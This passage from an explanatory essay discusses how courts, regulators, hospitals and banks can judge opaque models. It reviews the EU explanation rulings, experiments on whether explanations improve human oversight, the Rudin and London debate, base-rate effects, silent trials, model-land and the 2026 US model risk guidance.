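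Belrose and Pope are right that access matters, since it lets auditors run tests that outsiders can't. But access becomes more valuable as people learn what a network's parts do. Calling the network a white box could lead a regulator to think people have already learned this, which is the same mistake Andreessen Horowitz encouraged.

### What the law demands

European courts have had to decide how much a company must explain when its method is both complicated and secret. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer might not pay. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that ran the check, did not want to disclose how the check worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025.

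The court held that a person in this position has the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

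The court asked for something close to understanding, in the sense of knowing what would change if a fact about the customer were different. It did not have to settle whether the credit check was a black box. A company can sometimes show what would change without looking inside the model, even if nobody can follow how the model works. For example, it could run the model once with the customer's real income of 2,000 euros a month, which leads to a refusal, and again with 2,300 euros, which leads to an acceptance.

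A company can accurately tell a rejected customer that they would have passed with a higher income and still leave out a lot. The customer might also have passed with one fewer loan or a different postcode, and the company chooses which of these to mention. It may prefer to mention income rather than postcode. The explanation also describes how a higher income would change the model's output, not how likely the customer would be to pay the bill if their income actually rose.

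The European Union's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for judging creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the maker must design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. If an organisation relies on such a system for a decision that seriously affects somebody, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

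The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its right to an explanation arguably already applies. But the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the same chapter as Article 13, so a bank might argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

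## What should a decision-maker check before relying on an opaque model?

A doctor, lender or judge needs help while deciding whether to act on a model's output, whereas a legal right to an explanation helps someone who has already been refused. The most common proposal is to attach an explanation to every output, such as a list of the factors that counted most or a highlighted area on a scan, in the hope that decision-makers will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In experiments, explanations have usually helped people follow correct outputs more than they have helped them overrule wrong ones.

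### Explanations in experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people find a model easier to correct when they can read its formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a formula's help. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

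People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact version as a black box, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates. Everyone also saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the New York version of the experiment, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this odd apartment much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

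The people who could see the formula probably had too much to read. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. Those who could see the formula were also better at correcting the model when they had made their own estimate before seeing it. A bank could easily do both, by asking loan officers to write down a judgement before they open the score and by flagging applicants who are unlike those in the training data.

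Explanations can also look more useful than they are. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that persuaded people to accept more of the AI's answers, even a poor explanation, would have raised their score, and they would have done best by accepting all of them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this weakness in earlier studies that favoured explanations, so for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* they recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was only about as good as a person.

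One task was to judge whether a beer review was favourable. People alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level got 89 per cent. Also highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made no real difference, with people getting 88 per cent. On this task, and on logic questions from the American law school admission test, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

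Professionals might be harder to mislead than people recruited online. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, when they saw the assessment of a normal model or of one the researchers had deliberately biased.

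| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points, and explanations recovered only about two of those points, which could be due to chance. One biased model rated pneumonia likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes the explanations as heatmaps of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model was using, which could highlight something irrelevant such as low bone density. To catch the mistake, a clinician had to realise that the model was using low bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia.

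Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Real products may be wrong less often, but a hospital should not assume that a model is safe just because a radiologist looks at every output.

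Language models can now write fluent explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made about 6,400 predictions with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when it gave only its prediction, but their predictions were no more accurate.

The benefit of explanations may depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to choose the missing panel in visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent. Seeing an explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate (49 per cent). In another of their experiments, 80 people answered law school logic questions with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its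 answers got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent.

Two-thirds of that 24-point gain came from people trusting the AI more. They accepted 89 per cent of its correct answers instead of 62.5 per cent, which added 16 points. They also corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 27.5 per cent, which added the other 8. Explanations are supposed to produce this second improvement, and they may have done so here because a logic question, unlike an X-ray, contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. Even with the explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The study was also small, with only 20 people in each group.

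*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI explained itself. That would make sense if explanations mainly lead people to accept more advice, which helps when the AI is better than the person. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

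A decision-maker can test explanations before relying on them. For example, a hospital could include known mistakes in a rehearsal and compare how many its staff catch with and without the explanations.

### A readable model or a tested one?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should use models they can read instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. An explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it in place of the original, so an explanation of this kind must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the original in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

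An imitation can also match the original's outputs while using different information. If a court's model predicts new arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, a second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race, even though the original never used it. Heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the heatmap explaining why a picture of a husky was labeled "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

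The argument about imitations does not apply to explanations that come from running the original model. If a lender reruns its model with a higher income, for example, the result is exactly true of that model.

Rudin's proposal also depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin reports that three rules predict new arrests as well as COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see at once that these rules ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know that. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks get 1 per cent of them wrong, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

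1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her claim is most convincing for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. A decision-maker offered an opaque score built from such a table can ask for a readable model fitted to the same data and require the seller to show that the opaque one is better. This comparison isn't possible for a large language model, because nobody can offer a readable alternative.

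Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, took nearly the opposite view in 2019. He pointed out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. But they had good evidence that both drugs worked. London argued that patients would be worse off if hospitals gave up accuracy for explanations.

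Explanations in medicine have also been wrong. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning of sudden death, so they gave patients drugs to suppress them. The reasoning was easy to follow, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But when researchers tested two of the drugs in a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

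London's comparison with drugs implies that a model needs more than accuracy on old records, because doctors trust a drug after trials of what happens to the people who take it. The neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia was accurate on past patients, but if a trial had let it decide who went home, its probable mistake about asthma could have killed people. A readable model revealed the danger without such a trial, which supports Rudin's side. But the doctors recognized the danger only because they already knew about asthma, and they might have believed the same curve for a less familiar disease.

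A drug also stays the same from one year to the next, but a company may update its model every month, so a hospital may learn little from an old trial about the version it is using. A hospital loses little by choosing a readable model that is about as accurate, and it gains another way to find mistakes. If no such model exists, it should apply London's standard and test the opaque model again after each important change.

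### What a good record covers

Durán and Formanek make an argument like London's about computer simulations. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that mostly gives true results, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most cooks, for example, trust their kitchen scales without knowing how they work. Durán and Formanek look for four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of the program against known answers and real measurements, results that hold when the assumptions change, a history of success with similar methods, and expert judgement.

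Beisbart objects that they overlook the difference between solving a model's equations correctly and having the right equations. A climate model might pass every test of its arithmetic and still represent clouds poorly. Someone relying on a simulation should therefore ask whether a successful test checked the calculations or the equations themselves.

A good record is evidence of reliability only under conditions like those in which the record was made. Kitchen scales that are accurate to five grams work well for flour but can't measure a gram of saffron. The 3/*n* rule for a run without failures also applies only under conditions like those of the run.

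A model that works equally well on every patient can still be trustworthy in one place and not in another. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 90 per cent of people who have a disease and 5 per cent of people who don't. A hospital uses it on 10,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where 10 per cent have the disease, and on 10,000 members of the public, of whom 1 per cent have it.

| | Specialist clinic | General public |
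| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |

If *p* is the share of people who have the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

How much a doctor should trust a model's alarm depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. An alarm in the clinic means the patient is probably ill, but a doctor screening the public should expect most alarms to be false. Neither doctor can learn this from an explanation of one output, because the heatmap for a given scan would look the same in both places.

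A small local trial would show how often the model's alarms are correct. If the hospital followed up 50 alarms, it would expect about 33 to be correct in the clinic and about 8 among the public. It would have to screen only about 850 members of the public to get 50 alarms. Finding out how many ill people the model misses takes more work, because only about one in 940 members of the public without an alarm has the disease. The hospital would have to examine thousands of apparently healthy people to find a handful of misses.

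In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried this kind of check on a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared the alarms with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7 per cent of the stays, and the alarm went off in 18 per cent. Only 12 per cent of those alarms were correct, and the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Its maker had reported much better results. The check required only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, not an understanding of how the model worked.

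A hospital can run such a trial silently, by recording a new model's outputs for a few months without showing them to doctors. This protects patients while the hospital learns how often the model is right. A silent trial does not show what will happen once doctors act on the outputs, and a model with the asthma pattern could pass it as easily as a test on old records. The hospital then needs a second stage, perhaps introducing the model on some wards and comparing them with the others.

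A decision-maker also has to decide what would count as success. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, suggests asking first which decision a tool will change. "Predicts deterioration" is too vague an aim, because a nurse who sees the warning might check the patient again, order a test or call for a transfer, and a false alarm has different consequences in each case. The guide also suggests asking whether the developers studied similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong, and who will be accountable.

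### Getting out of model-land

Hospitals can compare a model's alarms with diagnoses within weeks, but a government planning a flood barrier for 2100 cannot wait to see whether its climate model was right. *Escape from Model-Land*, a 2019 paper by Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, discusses this problem. Model-land is an imaginary place where the model describes the world perfectly, so if the model gives a 5 per cent chance of a flood, that is the chance of a flood. Modellers can do useful work under that assumption, but people who act on the figure face the real chance of a flood, which may be different.

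David Viniar, the chief financial officer of the bank Goldman Sachs, gave a good example of being stuck in model-land when he said in August 2007 that the bank had seen price movements of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price movements followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the history of the universe. The bank's model was wrong about how often prices move sharply.

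Thompson and Smith describe two ways to get from a model's output to a judgement about the real world. The first is to compare many forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do. If it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, people can use the figure without correction, at least while conditions stay similar. If it rains on only 50 per cent of those days, the forecasters can correct the figure.

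The second way is for forecasts that are too distant or too unusual to have such a record. Experts then have to judge how far the model can be trusted, and state that judgement openly. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range of warming that covered 90 per cent of its models' results and put the chance that it contained the real figure at only 66 per cent or more. The panel lowered the figure by expert judgement, because the reduction could not be calculated from the models.

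Smith has also urged modellers to state the chance of a big surprise, meaning that events will show the model to be badly wrong. Even a rough figure can change a decision. Suppose a model puts the chance that water will overtop a barrier at 1 per cent. Experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and that in that case the risk could be 20 per cent. The overall risk is then

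0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029,

or nearly 3 per cent. Most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so the government would gain little by having the model calculate its 1 per cent more precisely. It might do better to build foundations that can carry a higher wall later.

### How banks are expected to check their models

Banks use models to approve loans, set aside reserves and look for money laundering, and American supervisors have told them since 2011 how to check these models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 version. It describes three parts of validation, which means finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are.

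In the first part, a bank examines whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. The agencies accept that studying the theory behind a model may not always be practical, and that comparing the model with others or measuring its interpretability may work better. Next, the bank compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, such as how many borrowers defaulted. It then keeps monitoring the model as the bank's customers, products and markets change. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

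The guidance also recommends "effective challenge" from people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious fault in a director's favourite model may be unable to get it fixed. A bank that buys a model may not see the code, but it should still learn in outline how the model works and keep checking its results. Banks should also consider their models together, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

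These recommendations are not binding. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from them, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and changing quickly. A bank can therefore find detailed advice on checking a credit scorecard but must rely on its general risk controls for a language model that summarises loan files. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. State supervisors have gone further. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook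 for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, has published questions, document lists and risk levels that examiners may use when they inspect AI.

### Choosing a remedy

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, recommend treating avoidable opacity differently from opacity that comes with a complex model. They imagine a welfare agency whose computer rejects applicants without giving a reason. The agency can fix much of this by writing clearer letters, documenting its rules and adding an appeal. For a neural network that reads X-rays, they suggest limits on what it may do without a doctor, records of each diagnosis and a patient's right to see a human expert.

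Herrera and Calderón want people to trust the institutions that oversee a system when nobody can fully explain it. This is reasonable only if outsiders can check the institutions too. British courts trusted the Post Office's account of its Horizon accounting software for years, and the Post Office's good reputation made the mistake harder to find. An overseer earns more trust if it publishes failures and lets others repeat its tests.

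The table lists each cause of ignorance and what might reduce it. Some ignorance will always remain, and for events unlike any in the record, a decision-maker can only plan for the possibility of being wrong.

| Why people don't know | What could reduce it | What to do about the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | Disclosure to users, or to an auditor or court that keeps the secret | Test the model on local cases, or refuse to use it |
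| Cost | More tests, starting where a mistake would do the most harm | Use the model only for the kinds of case already tested |
| Complexity | A readable model, or research into what the parts do | Rely on trials, and repeat them after each important change |
| Error growth | Better measurements and equations, up to the prediction horizon | Update forecasts often, and beyond the horizon plan for a range of outcomes |
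| Missing data | Recording the missing fact, or running an experiment | Treat the output as an average for similar people, and let individuals add what the file leaves out |
| Conditions with no precedent | Nothing beforehand, though monitoring can reveal the change sooner | Plan for surprise with reserves, choices that can be reversed and someone who has the power to switch the model off |
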